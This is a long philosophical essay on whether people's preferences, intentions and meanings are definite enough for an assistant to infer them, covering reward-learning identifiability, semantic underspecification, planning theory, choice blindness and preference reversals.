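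Now let −R be the reward function with every score reversed, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. So −p(R) = p(−R), and therefore

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If two people want opposite things, and one competently pursues what she wants while the other competently pursues the opposite of what she wants, they will act in exactly the same way.

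Suppose the manager always chooses a nearby restaurant over a distant one. At least three accounts of her fit:

| How she chooses | Reward for nearby | Reward for distant | What she does | What a helper should book to maximise her reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | nearby | nearby |
| Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | nearby | distant |
| Takes the nearby one whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | nearby | either |

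Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest account gives the observer little reason to reject the rival interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The account in which she wants nothing is also simple, since it needs little more than a description of her behaviour.

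They also argue that the account we would consider sensible is complicated, because it has to say how much each of a person's biases affects her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include details like this, so they conjecture that it must be more complicated than the degenerate accounts, and they support this with informal arguments.

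An analogy with physics gives a reason to doubt this conjecture. A single "law" that listed everything that happens would fit the universe perfectly, but the real laws and starting conditions may give a much shorter description. Likewise, a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. This reply works less well against the reversed pair, which differs from the sensible pair by only a few instructions.

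Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot supply the *normative assumptions* an observer needs, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, and infer that people must already share some normative assumptions.

We need only a modest assumption to exclude the reversed pair. Wanting something seems to consist partly in being disposed to pursue it, so it makes little sense to say that a person wants what she always competently avoids. Lewis's requirement that Karl's desires make sense of his actions excludes the reversed pair for the same reason. We cannot establish this requirement by observing the manager, but few people would reject it.

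Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which lets an observer compare how she acts in different circumstances. The reversed pair still fits perfectly, so they needed a further assumption, such as that the person is close to rational.

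Even if we assume that a person is perfectly rational, some rival interpretations remain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof that, under this assumption, an observer can identify a reward function only up to bonuses that cancel out. Suppose we add a bonus to the manager's reward function for boarding a tram to the market and deduct the same amount, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves the market. She will choose the same journeys as before. But if the city reroutes the tram, she still gets the bonus for boarding, so under the altered function she may now choose a different journey.

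### Which rivals would change what a helper does

Some rival interpretations never affect what a helper should do. The Sun and Moon swap is one example. Multiplying all the manager's rewards by ten is another, because her ranking of restaurants stays the same. But reversing the rewards would make the assistant send the team across the city.

Other rival interpretations match in every case so far and differ in new ones, as plus and quus do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments. Two accounts of what the system believes fit everything observers have seen. Then patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one account, the system expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%. On the other, it expects 80% and 40%,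 so it would make the opposite choice. The paper also shows that past behaviour sometimes rules out a choice in a new situation, and is more likely to do so if similar conditions were common before.

An assistant has little reason to worry about quus, because people who have learned arithmetic reliably give the sum when the numbers get larger. But he does have to worry when two rival interpretations are both sensible. Suppose the manager has booked the same restaurant near the office for two years. She may love it, or she may book it out of habit. Both explanations fit her record and make her seem reasonable. If she loves it, he should book it again, but if it is only a habit, he might do better to suggest somewhere new. He can ask her, but her answer may depend on how he asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

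## Does a speaker intend one definite proposition?

Even if we set aside the global doubts and grant that the manager's words have their usual meanings and that her thoughts really are about restaurants and trams, she may not have meant one definite thing by her message. On the traditional account that grew out of Grice's work, what a speaker means by a statement is a *proposition*, a claim that can be true or false whatever words express it. A listener understands her by working out which proposition she intended. Several philosophers now argue that in ordinary conversation there is usually no such proposition.

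### Every beer is in the bucket

Ray Buchanan set out the puzzle in 2010. *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context* (Peet 2023) retells Buchanan's main example. Chet and Tim are students about to give a party. Chet has persuaded Tim that sophisticated guests don't drink from a keg, so they have bought cases of imported bottled beer and put them on ice in a plastic bucket in the back yard. An hour before the party, Tim asks whether they are ready, and Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket."

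Chet could mean every beer they bought at the corner shop, every beer they have set aside for the guests, or every beer in the flat, but he doesn't mean every beer in the world. The three possible readings are different propositions. If a flatmate has left a can of lager in the fridge, then not every beer in the flat is in the bucket, but every beer from the shop may still be. Chet has done nothing to show Tim which one he has in mind, and Tim doesn't need to know.

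The argument uses two assumptions about intention:

- It is irrational to intend something if it is irrational to believe that you will succeed.
- You cannot intend something if you are indifferent to whether it happens.

If Chet meant the reading about the corner shop, he intended Tim to arrive at it. But he has given Tim no way to tell it from the other readings, so he cannot reasonably expect Tim to arrive at it, and by the first assumption he cannot rationally intend him to. Nor does he care whether Tim thinks of the shop or of the guests, so by the second assumption he does not intend Tim to arrive at this reading. The same goes for every other reading. Chet therefore intends no particular proposition, although he plainly meant something and Tim understood him.

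The argument depends more on the second assumption. Peet acknowledges that the first has well-known counterexamples, though some philosophers have tried to answer them. For instance, a golfer seems able to intend to hole a long putt that she expects to miss. But even if Chet can intend a result he doesn't expect, he doesn't intend one particular reading when he would be just as happy with another.

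Buchanan rejects the suggestion that Chet meant all the readings together. He argues that their conjunction is just one more proposition that Chet did not mean, since Tim can understand Chet without thinking of the shop, the guests and the flat. Alex Davies points out that the readings always share some weaker claim, which Tim must at least grasp. Peet accepts this, but the traditional account needs a proposition that Tim must grasp and that is always enough for understanding, and grasping the weaker claim is only sometimes enough.

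### Tall test tubes

Vague words raise the same problem. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, imagines a chemist and her assistant in front of a row of test tubes ranging in height from 10 cm to 25 cm. If she says, "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid," he knows which one she means. Her use of "the" implies that only one tube counts as tall, and that one must be the tallest.

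But she might say, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." This rules out the possibility that the acid is only in the 22 cm tubes if tubes must be at least 24 cm to count as tall, but not if 21 cm is enough. What she said depends on a cutoff she has not mentioned and probably not chosen, yet her assistant seems to understand her. By contrast, he would not understand "I want you to clean this test tube" if she pointed at nothing, and if she had no particular tube in mind, she would not have meant anything by it.

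Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. They can say that the community's use of "tall" fixes a cutoff, and that the chemist and her assistant both mean "tall" in that sense. MacFarlane is willing to grant that a community could fix a cutoff this way, but he answers that a speaker can still use the word in many ways. "Those children are tall" might mean tall for their class, their school or their city. Even when the comparison group is settled, a word can be used in more than one way. In Delia Graff Fara's example, a twenty-year-old dog is old for a dog because hardly any dogs live so long, but a fourteen-year-old dog can be old for a dog merely because it is past its prime.

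The community's usage permits all of these, so a listener cannot tell from it which one the speaker intended. If you ask her, she will probably say she had none of them specifically in mind. If she does choose one, she may be deciding on the spot.

### A boy in the park

Schiffer concludes, more radically, that the man in the park who says, "A boy was here a little while ago," does not mean any precise proposition. If he did, he would be using "here" to refer to an area with exact edges. But countless such areas surround him, and many differ by less than he can see. Any way he has of thinking about one of them would fit the next one equally well. He also knows that the woman could not tell which one he meant, and he has no reason to want her to. So he does not refer to any of them. "A little while ago" raises the same difficulty, because a precise stretch of time would need an exact first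 and last instant.

Schiffer rejects the suggestion that the man referred to an area with blurred edges. If such areas exist, they come in as many barely different versions as the sharp ones, and the man cannot single out one of those either. The argument shows of each candidate proposition that he definitely did not mean it, so the problem is not merely that it is unclear which one he meant.

"Boy" seems to have a more constant meaning than "here", but who counts as a boy also varies with context. An eighteen-year-old can be the tallest boy on his school's basketball team, and a man of twenty-seven can be the boy from Boston someone is marrying. But if a department has six professors over forty and one who is twenty-seven, calling them six men and one boy would be a misuse of the word.

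Schiffer still thinks that the man told the woman something true. We can correctly report that he said a boy had been there, even though there is no proposition that he said. The same reasoning applies to the belief that led him to speak, so the problem is already present in his thought before he puts it into words. Some facts would clearly have made his remark true or false. It was true if a five-year-old boy had been within three metres of him eight minutes earlier, and false if the only person within a kilometre in the previous two hours was a woman of ninety.

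Those clear cases are what a listener needs. The woman has learned where to start looking for her son.

### Has the listener really understood?

A speaker can leave open what a context-sensitive expression stands for without disrupting the conversation. The philosopher Jeffrey King calls this *felicitous underspecification*. Someone watching surfers says, "Those guys are good," without having decided whether the group includes one or two people at its edge. A couple planning a wedding in California agree to use "a local firm" without settling whether that means local to the town or to the county. This can happen even without vagueness, since there may be only two candidates. For example, "those guys" might stand for Abe, Bob, Cindy and Maria plus either Zeke or Sid.

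One could reply that these speakers have failed to communicate but don't mind. If I shout "Break that glass!" at a row of glasses without indicating one, I haven't told you which glass to break, but I may get all I wanted whichever one you break. MacFarlane mentions this explanation, but he takes King to hold that the listener has missed nothing.

The doubter's explanation fits the example of the glass. It is much less attractive as a general account, because if nearly every utterance is vague, it implies that nearly every conversation fails without anyone noticing. It also puts Chet's remark, which Tim simply accepts, in the same category as "I want you to clean this test tube", which would make the assistant ask which one.

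Another way to save the traditional account is to look for a proposition that both people can identify without knowing the details. In an example from Robert Stalnaker, you and a friend hear a woman talking in the next room, and your friend says, "That is either Zsa Zsa Gabor or Elizabeth Anscombe." You don't know which woman "that" refers to, but you can take your friend to mean that the woman in the next room, whoever she is, is one of those two. Perhaps the chemist likewise meant that some of the tubes above the cutoff, wherever it lies, contain acid.

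MacFarlane objects that the facts settle who is talking in the next room, but nothing settles a cutoff for "tall" if the chemist's intentions don't, and people who use the word don't normally assume that something does. If the move worked anyway, it would also work for "I want you to clean this test tube", which the assistant could take to be about whichever tube "this" refers to.

### Templates and clouds

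In 2010, Buchanan proposed that Chet meant a *proposition type* rather than a proposition. A proposition type is like a template, "every beer that is ... is in the bucket that is ...", with limits on how a listener may fill the gaps. Chet intends Tim to arrive at some proposition that fits the template, and can reasonably expect him to, but doesn't care which one.

Several philosophers have proposed similar views, on which a speaker puts forward a *cloud* of propositions. MacFarlane, in *Seeing Through the Clouds*, asks what happens when people accept such a remark. On Stalnaker's model of conversation, they add what the speaker said to the *common ground*, the claims that everyone present takes for granted. Suppose Tim and a friend both accept Chet's remark, but Tim is thinking of the beer from the shop and the friend of the beer for the guests. Unless everyone already knows that these are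 the same bottles, the two have accepted different claims, and nobody can say what they have added to the common ground. Buchanan could require them both to recognise Chet's template, but many similar templates would fit what Chet said, so the original puzzle would arise again for templates.

David Braun and Theodore Sider hold that a speaker who uses a vague sentence in the ordinary way should make sure that every proposition in the cloud is true. In MacFarlane's test case, everyone knows that Richard is between 190 and 195 cm tall, and the acceptable cutoffs for "tall" run from 185 to 195 cm. "Richard is tall" is then true on every acceptable cutoff only if he is 195 cm. If someone measured him at 191 cm, the speaker would have to take the remark back, which nobody would expect. The surfer example is worse for this view, because someone who says that those guys are the only people on the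 beach who can surf would be implying both that Sid can surf and that he can't.

According to Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, a speaker needs grounds for only one proposition in the cloud, and the listener responds to the strongest one on which she has a reasonable opinion. When Alex tells Billy that the keys might be in the car, he could mean that his own information leaves this possibility open, that Billy's does, or that their combined information does. The claim about their combined information is the strongest, because any possibility it leaves open is also left open by each person's own information. Billy has just searched the car, so she can respond to that claim by saying, "No, they can't be."

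The rule fails if Alex says that the keys are *probably* in the car. Something can be probable given what Alex knows and improbable given what they both know, or vice versa, so none of the three claims is the strongest. In most conversations, the listener's interpretation is no more definite than the speaker's intention. When Tim answers "Yep", he probably hasn't chosen between the shop and the guests either.

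### Undecided about a word

MacFarlane agrees that a speaker says one thing, but he gives a different account of what kind of thing it is. On his view, "Richard is tall" is partly a claim about Richard and partly a proposal about how to use the word "tall". His evidence is how people talk about borderline cases. If we know Richard's exact height and still hesitate to call him tall, it would be odd to say "Richard is probably tall", but natural to say "We could count Richard as tall". We hesitate because we haven't decided where to draw the line, not because we don't know where it falls.

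People do draw exact lines of this kind when they have a reason to. MacFarlane mentions a film about Welsh villagers who carried material to the top of a hill called the Garth to raise it past 1,000 feet, the height at which it would be labeled a mountain on official maps.

To describe what a vague remark says, he borrows an idea from Allan Gibbard, the *hyperplan*. This is an imaginary plan so complete that it settles every possible choice, including where to draw the line for "tall". Once we have fixed the comparison group, the content of "Richard is tall" is the set of all pairs (*w*, *h*) such that

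Richard's height in *w* ≥ the cutoff for "tall" set by *h*,

where *w* is a way the world might be and *h* is a hyperplan. A small case shows how this works. Say that Richard might be 186, 189 or 192 cm tall, and that the people talking are undecided between cutoffs of 185, 188 and 191 cm. Accepting the remark rules out three of the nine combinations:

| Richard's height | Cutoff 185 cm | Cutoff 188 cm | Cutoff 191 cm |
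|---|---|---|---|
| 186 cm | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| 189 cm | open | open | ruled out |
| 192 cm | open | open | open |

The remark links Richard's height to the cutoff without fixing either, since each height and each cutoff survives in at least one combination. If someone later measures him at 189 cm, the highest cutoff is ruled out. If the people in the conversation instead agree on a cutoff of 191 cm, they are committed to the claim that he is 192 cm tall. The account therefore avoids the trouble that Braun and Sider had with the tape measure, because a new measurement narrows the range of cutoffs without requiring the speaker to take anything back.

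Hyperplans can also distinguish a detail that someone has not settled from one that she is indifferent to. If a shopper is undecided between Crest and Colgate toothpaste, Gibbard includes some hyperplans that choose Crest and others that choose Colgate. If she has decided that either will do, he includes only hyperplans that permit both. MacFarlane thinks that indecision is enough to explain vagueness, and leaves open whether hyperplans for words can represent indifference too.

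Chet seems indifferent between his readings. The chemist is more likely to be undecided, and she would want a say if the assistant had to move the tall tubes to a locked cabinet.

MacFarlane has since developed his view in a book, *Word and Plan* (2026). In *Underspecification and Communication* (2024), Buchanan accepts much of what the view claims about vagueness but argues that it does not solve the puzzle about communication. If the content of "I should smoke" comes from the meanings of the words alone, it permits plans in which the speaker smokes notebook paper from a pipe in sub-zero weather. Hardly anyone has a plan that open. The speaker plans to have a cigarette soon and has already ruled out many other ways of smoking. But if the content is the speaker's actual plan, no listener could identify it exactly, because countless other plans differ from it only slightly. For example, one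 might rule out smoking within the next four minutes, and another within the next five.

A listener doesn't have to identify one definite proposition either. In Buchanan's version of the party, Chet's plan for using "every beer" covers all the beer in the flat. Tim wrongly believes that Chet keeps a secret emergency supply in the attic, so he takes "every beer" to cover only what they bought and what is for the guests. Tim has the wrong hyperplans but still understands the remark.

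Buchanan argues that the common ground does not narrow the content by the right amount, as a defender might say it does, because what a speaker means depends on the speaker's own intentions. The common ground can at most help others to discover those intentions. In his example, a man at a company retreat is eating a terrible bowl of chilli while a colleague talks at him about her diet. Asked if he is all right, he says, "I've had enough." Everyone who relies on the common ground thinks he means the chilli, but he means the colleague, or perhaps the job.

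This objection seems right about understanding. If understanding required an exact match, replacing ordinary propositions with sets of hyperplans would only add more candidates. The objection is weaker against the idea that people leave the boundaries of words undecided and settle them as needed. Buchanan himself suspects that in these cases the speaker asserts no single thing. He compares them with Grice's professor, who writes in a reference only that the student, Jones, is punctual and has excellent handwriting. The professor is hinting that Jones is not bright, or has no talent for the subject, or should not get the place, and nobody insists that exactly one of these was the hint. Buchanan admits that he does not know how to reconcile this with the usual models of common ground.

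### Many partial intentions

Peet thinks we can keep ordinary propositions if we give up the assumption that Chet's intentions are all-or-nothing. He takes an example from Richard Holton. A storm has blown a tree across your drive. You might lever it away with a crowbar, cut it up with a chainsaw or drag it off with the car, but you aren't sure that any of these will work. You book a tree company for the afternoon, with the option to cancel, and load the crowbar, the chainsaw and a rope into a wheelbarrow. You *partially intend* each method. You aren't committed to any one of them, and you don't intend to use them all.

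In the same way, Chet partially intends Tim to arrive at the proposition about the shop, partially intends him to arrive at the one about the guests, and so on. Each would serve Chet's purpose of letting Tim know that the beer needs no more attention. Tim understands if he arrives at any one of these propositions and recognises that Chet partially intended it.

Some invented figures show how this answers the puzzle. Say that Chet expects Tim to settle on just one reading, with these chances:

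| What Tim takes Chet to mean | Chance | Would Tim have understood? |
|---|---|---|
| Every beer from the shop | 40% | yes |
| Every beer for the guests | 30% | yes |
| Every beer in the flat | 20% | yes |
| Something else | 10% | no |

Chet should not expect Tim to arrive at any particular interpretation, since even the most likely one has only a 40% chance. But he can reasonably expect to be understood, because the chance that Tim arrives at one of the admissible interpretations is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90%.

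The same figures would also fit a simpler view, on which Chet has one ordinary intention, that Tim should arrive at one reading or another. In the tree case, Holton replies that a single intention to move the tree somehow would not explain why you telephoned the company. Each partial intention explains a particular thing you did. But Chet only spoke one sentence, which serves every reading equally well, and he may never have thought of the readings separately. The evidence that he has a cluster of intentions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that you do.

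### One message from several people

Peet's main reason for preferring clusters is that they also work for groups. The survivors of a plane crash use rubbish from a beach to write, "Everyone is stuck on this island. We would really like some help." They agree on the wording in a minute or so, and nobody raises the question of who "everyone" is. Each of them probably has a slightly different range of readings in mind:

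| Who "everyone" covers | Survivor 1 | Survivor 2 | Survivor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who reached the life rafts | yes | no | no |
| Those from the flight who are still alive | yes | yes | no |
| Those whose plane came down here this week | yes | yes | yes |
| Those in the area | no | yes | yes |
| Those the rescuers are looking for | no | no | yes |

If each survivor has a single intention directed at a template, no two of them intend the same thing, and it is hard to see what the group intends. Counting every reading that any member would accept would include too many readings. If one eccentric survivor had the British Parliament in mind, a pilot who took the message to be about stranded politicians would count as having understood it.

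Counting only the readings that all the templates share is also a mistake, as Peet shows with an example of two bank robbers. One intends for them to rob one of Fat Tony's businesses, and the other intends for them to rob a local bank. Fat Tony happens to own one local bank. The robbers will probably choose that bank once they talk, but until then they have no joint intention to rob it.

With partial intentions, all three survivors have an intention directed at the middle reading, so they share something. Peet fits this into Michael Bratman's account of joint intention, in which two people jointly intend to do something if each intends that they do it, each intends to do it through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

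The survivors may not have common knowledge of one another's readings, but Peet doubts that people ever strictly have it. He cites an argument by Harvey Lederman about two people looking at a mast 300 cm tall. Each must allow that it may look 3% shorter to the other, who must allow for another 3%, and so on. After 59 steps the figure is below 50 cm, so they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 50 cm.

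What the survivors meant also depends on how we combine the members' intentions. If a group intends only what all its members intend, the survivors meant only the middle reading. If a majority is enough, they also meant the readings on either side of it. Peet allows both rules, and nothing in the survivors' minds seems to favour either.

A pilot flying over the beach can ignore all this as long as every reading picks out the same people. But suppose a sailor wrecked there years before also lives on the island. He is in the area but was not on the plane, so a rescue crew deciding how many seats to send would get different answers from different readings. If the crew could radio the beach, the survivors might immediately agree that the sailor must come too, or they might start arguing.

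## How much has a speaker decided before speaking?

The survivors might argue over the sailor because none of them had thought about him when they wrote their message. A person speaking alone can also fail to consider a case. How much she has left undecided depends on how people form intentions, and whether she can tell a listener what she had decided depends on how well people know their own intentions.

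### Committed to an end

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people make in stages. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and do whatever seems best at the time. One reason is that thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. Another is that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

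Once the manager has decided to hold a dinner on Friday, she normally stops weighing up whether to hold one. Her intention raises a new question about where to go. It also rules out options that conflict with it, acting as what Bratman calls a *filter of admissibility*. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. A cab and a bus both fit his plans, so he chooses between them by comparing speed, convenience and cost.

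The limousine conflicts with his plan to meet his friend but not with his flight, so we have to look at all of a person's plans to see what that person has ruled out. Suppose the manager also intends to catch a train at half past nine and wants everyone, including a vegetarian colleague, to be able to eat.

| Possible booking | Do her plans exclude it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday at seven | yes | She intends to hold the dinner on Friday |
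| Friday at nine | yes | She would miss her train |
| A steakhouse with no vegetarian dishes | yes | One of the team could not eat there |
| One long table or two small ones | no | Nothing else she intends depends on it |
| A place where people share dishes | no | She has not thought about it |

Her plans rule out a nine o'clock booking, even if she never considered one. The assistant can't tell this from the message, but he would realize it if he knew about the train.

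People have good reasons to leave the rest open. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that nobody can foresee everything, so detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. Leaving details open also keeps more options available. They imagine a woman who decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but not which route to take or which credit card to use. Because she hasn't decided to pay in cash, she can still plan to spend all her cash at lunch.

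A shopper has to choose how to pay before she leaves the shop. Likewise, the manager needs a restaurant by Friday, but she may never need an opinion on the table's shape.

Her partial plan is still a fact about her, even though it doesn't contain an answer to every question he could ask. The plan explains why she turns down an invitation to the cinema on Friday and why she would object if the assistant booked Thursday.

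A speaker's plan can also differ from the plan she would have if she thought again. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, so it may be reasonable to go in anyway. Similarly, an assistant may correctly predict that the manager would prefer Saturday on reflection, but that doesn't show that she intends Saturday.

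*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges Bratman's claim that people settle on an end and then turn to the means, and concludes that they select both together. It draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from the outcomes of their choices. On this approach, a person plans by simulating what would follow from each action, so she can't judge how good a dinner would be without imagining ways of holding it. In experiments with two-stage choices, people's first choice depends on which options it is likely to lead to and how good those are.

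This seems right about deliberation, since the manager may well have pictured a particular trattoria before she decided on a dinner. But picturing it did not commit her to it. If the team ate somewhere else, she would not think her plan had failed.

### Details that wait until the moment of action

*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) distinguishes three levels at which people specify what they are going to do. A *distal intention*, such as the intention to have dinner with the team on Friday, describes an action in general terms and leaves much of it indeterminate. A *proximal intention* fits the plan to the situation the person perceives at the time and starts the action. *Motor intentions* guide the movements themselves. Pacherie says that anyone who forms a distal intention has to trust herself to work out the details when the time comes.

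People never consciously decide some of these details. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) note in *Intentions* that people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they are going to drink from it or turn it upside down. Chiara Brozzo objected that motor intentions aren't really intentions, partly because people have limited conscious access to them. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that they use the word "intention" in an unusual way, but reply that higher levels of intention keep a person's movements in line with her other plans.

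Delegating a task interrupts this process. If the manager were choosing the restaurant herself, she could look through the window, read the menu and decide what she thought of the noise and the prices. When the assistant chooses for her, he sees the menu and she doesn't, so she may never form a view on what he notices.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubted the view, held by many AI researchers at the time, that a plan is a set of instructions that determines what a person does at every level of detail. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) objected that when we say an action followed a plan, we only repeat that it was purposeful, without explaining how the person managed to do it. Her 1987 book of the same name gives the example of canoeists who stop above rapids and plan a route between the rocks. Once in the water, they have to respond to the current with whatever skill they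 have. The plan is a resource that puts them in a good position to use that skill.

Suchman's argument counts against the idea that people have a complete plan in their heads, but they could still have a partial one. The canoeists' plan to keep left still rules out setting off on the right. Her argument is also a reason to be careful about the parts that seem settled, because what a plan requires can depend on circumstances nobody considered. If the restaurant's kitchen floods on Friday afternoon, the manager may have to decide whether pizza in the office would count as the team dinner.

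### Do speakers know what they are about to say?

Writing or speaking is also an action, so a person might begin a sentence before she has decided what to say. The standard theory, which Willem Levelt set out in 1989, is that a speaker first forms a complete message and then turns it into words and sounds. Slips of the tongue are some evidence for this. Someone who says "a cuff of coffee" has produced the "f" of "coffee" too early, so she must have had the later word ready.

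*Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this theory with the views of Per Linell and Daniel Dennett. Linell holds that in most spontaneous conversation people start with a partly vague intention, which becomes more precise as they talk. Dennett suggests that several phrasings compete, and that speakers often learn exactly what they are saying by saying it. Slips of the tongue don't count against either view, because a speaker can have the next few words ready without having settled everything she means by them.

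Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested the standard theory in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* by making people say one word and hear themselves say another. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers who took a 250-word Stroop test, in which people see colour names printed in coloured letters and have to name the colour of the letters, ignoring what the word says. The participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked most outside sound.

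Four times during the test, the experimenters replaced the live sound with a recording the participant had made a little earlier. Someone who correctly said "grå" ("grey" in Swedish) heard herself say "grön" ("green"), or the other way round. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

The researchers left out failed trials and every swap that came after a participant had first detected one. Of the remaining 155 swaps, they looked most closely at those in which the recording was almost perfectly synchronised with the speech. Participants detected 32% of these, even counting vague suspicions. Across all timings, 91 swaps went undetected. The table shows what participants did in those 91 cases, using the example of someone who said "grey" and heard "green".

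| Response | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported saying "green" | 35 |
| Corrected herself without prompting, for instance with "I mean grey" | 15 |
| Answered "grey", but later explained that she had been correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

In the first three rows, which make up 85% of the undetected swaps, participants believed that they had said the wrong word.

In a critique, Meekings and colleagues recalculated the detection rate without these exclusions and got 73%. They also argued that hearing a recording through headphones is unlike hearing your own voice normally, since part of that sound reaches you through the bones of your head, and that the Stroop test is too demanding to represent ordinary conversation. In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015), Lind, Hall and colleagues replied that people who have caught one swap start listening for more, which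 they wouldn't do in everyday life. The detection rate for the first swap each participant heard is 38%. They also argued that the Stroop test makes errors unusually easy to notice, because the right answer has just been on the screen.

The 38% figure largely resolves the complaint about exclusions. It is less clear that the experiment is evidence about unsettled intentions. Every participant had said the right colour, and in 42 of the 91 undetected swaps the participant gave it again as a correction. Someone who says "I mean grey" knows which word she meant to say and is wrong only about which word she said. She may instead have been remembering the colour on the screen, but even then nothing suggests she was undecided when she spoke.

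So the experiment shows that people rely on hearing themselves to know which words they have spoken. To support Linell, it would have to include cases where people spoke without having an answer ready. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some naturalness to make the swaps possible, and say they want to use more natural tasks in future.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had already found a similar effect in people's choices, which they called *choice blindness*. In a 2005 experiment, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, but on three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one.

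Participants noticed about 13% of the switches at once, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned later. Many then explained why they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. Some praised features, such as earrings, that the face they had originally chosen didn't have. People were no better at noticing when the two faces looked less alike.

In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did the same with moral opinions, using a trick questionnaire that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected.

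These studies show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but not that they had no preference when they chose, because a person can have a preference and then lose track of it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested this in 2013 by repeating the experiment with faces. Before some participants explained their choice, an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had made it. These participants detected 80% of the switches, so they could usually remember something about their original choice.

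In another study, Johansson and Hall, with Nick Chater and others, asked people to choose between the same faces again, and people tended to prefer the face that the experimenter had falsely told them they had chosen the first time. This makes it harder to check a speaker's intent by asking about it afterwards, because a mistaken account of what she wanted can change what she wants next. The study shows that preferences can change after a choice, but it doesn't show how definite they were before it.

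### When the question decides the answer

The Las Vegas gamblers, who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, provide better evidence that people had not decided beforehand. Nobody deceived them, and they could see the bets each time, so they didn't have to remember anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic had first found the effect in a laboratory in 1971. In that experiment, 127 of the 173 participants later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

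Their explanation was that a question about price draws attention to how much a bet can win. People start from that amount and reduce it to allow for the chance of losing, but they don't reduce it enough. When they choose between the bets, they give more weight to the probabilities.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found the same kind of conflict in 1988 with a decision about road safety. They told participants that about 600 people died each year in traffic accidents and described two programmes for reducing the number:

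| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

Of the participants asked to choose between the two programmes, 67% picked X. Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who put the cost of X at $40 million, for example, implied that $55 million was too much and that Y was therefore better. By this measure, only 4% favoured X.

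A defender of settled preferences could say that one of these questions measures them badly. A bathroom scale may give a different reading on a carpet, but the person standing on it still has a weight. We can check the scale by moving it to a hard floor and comparing it with others. For preferences, we would need some independent reason to think that either choosing or filling in the number reveals what people really prefer.

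The participants had presumably decided that they wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, as almost anyone would, but they seem not to have decided how much of one to give up for the other. Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 for each additional death prevented, and few people have a view on whether that is worth it.

The manager may be in the same position. She wants a nice restaurant and a short journey, but may never have considered how much nicer a restaurant would have to be to justify another ten minutes on the tram. Her answer could then depend on whether the assistant asks her to choose between two restaurants or to name the longest journey she would accept. If she has organised dozens of these dinners, she is more likely to have a stable answer, because she has made the same trade-off before.

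### Is there anything behind the answers?

Chater, a psychologist, draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that people make up their attitudes as they go along, and have no hidden store of beliefs, desires and motives that explains what they say. On his view, they mistake their improvisations for reports of something already there. He begins with Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Since she is fictional, there may be no fact about her true motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that a real woman who survived could not report her true motives either, because her explanation would be one more interpretation of her own behaviour.

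He thinks people improvise by drawing on memories of what they have thought and done before, much as a judge follows precedents, and that this is why a person's character can seem stable from one day to the next.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers had drawn a weaker conclusion from similar evidence in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He agrees that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, and often get it wrong. But he holds that the attitudes are real and affect what people do, even though people have no direct access to them. Choice blindness can't show whether Chater or Carruthers is right, because a person with no settled reason for her choice and a person mistaken about hers could give the same confident explanation.

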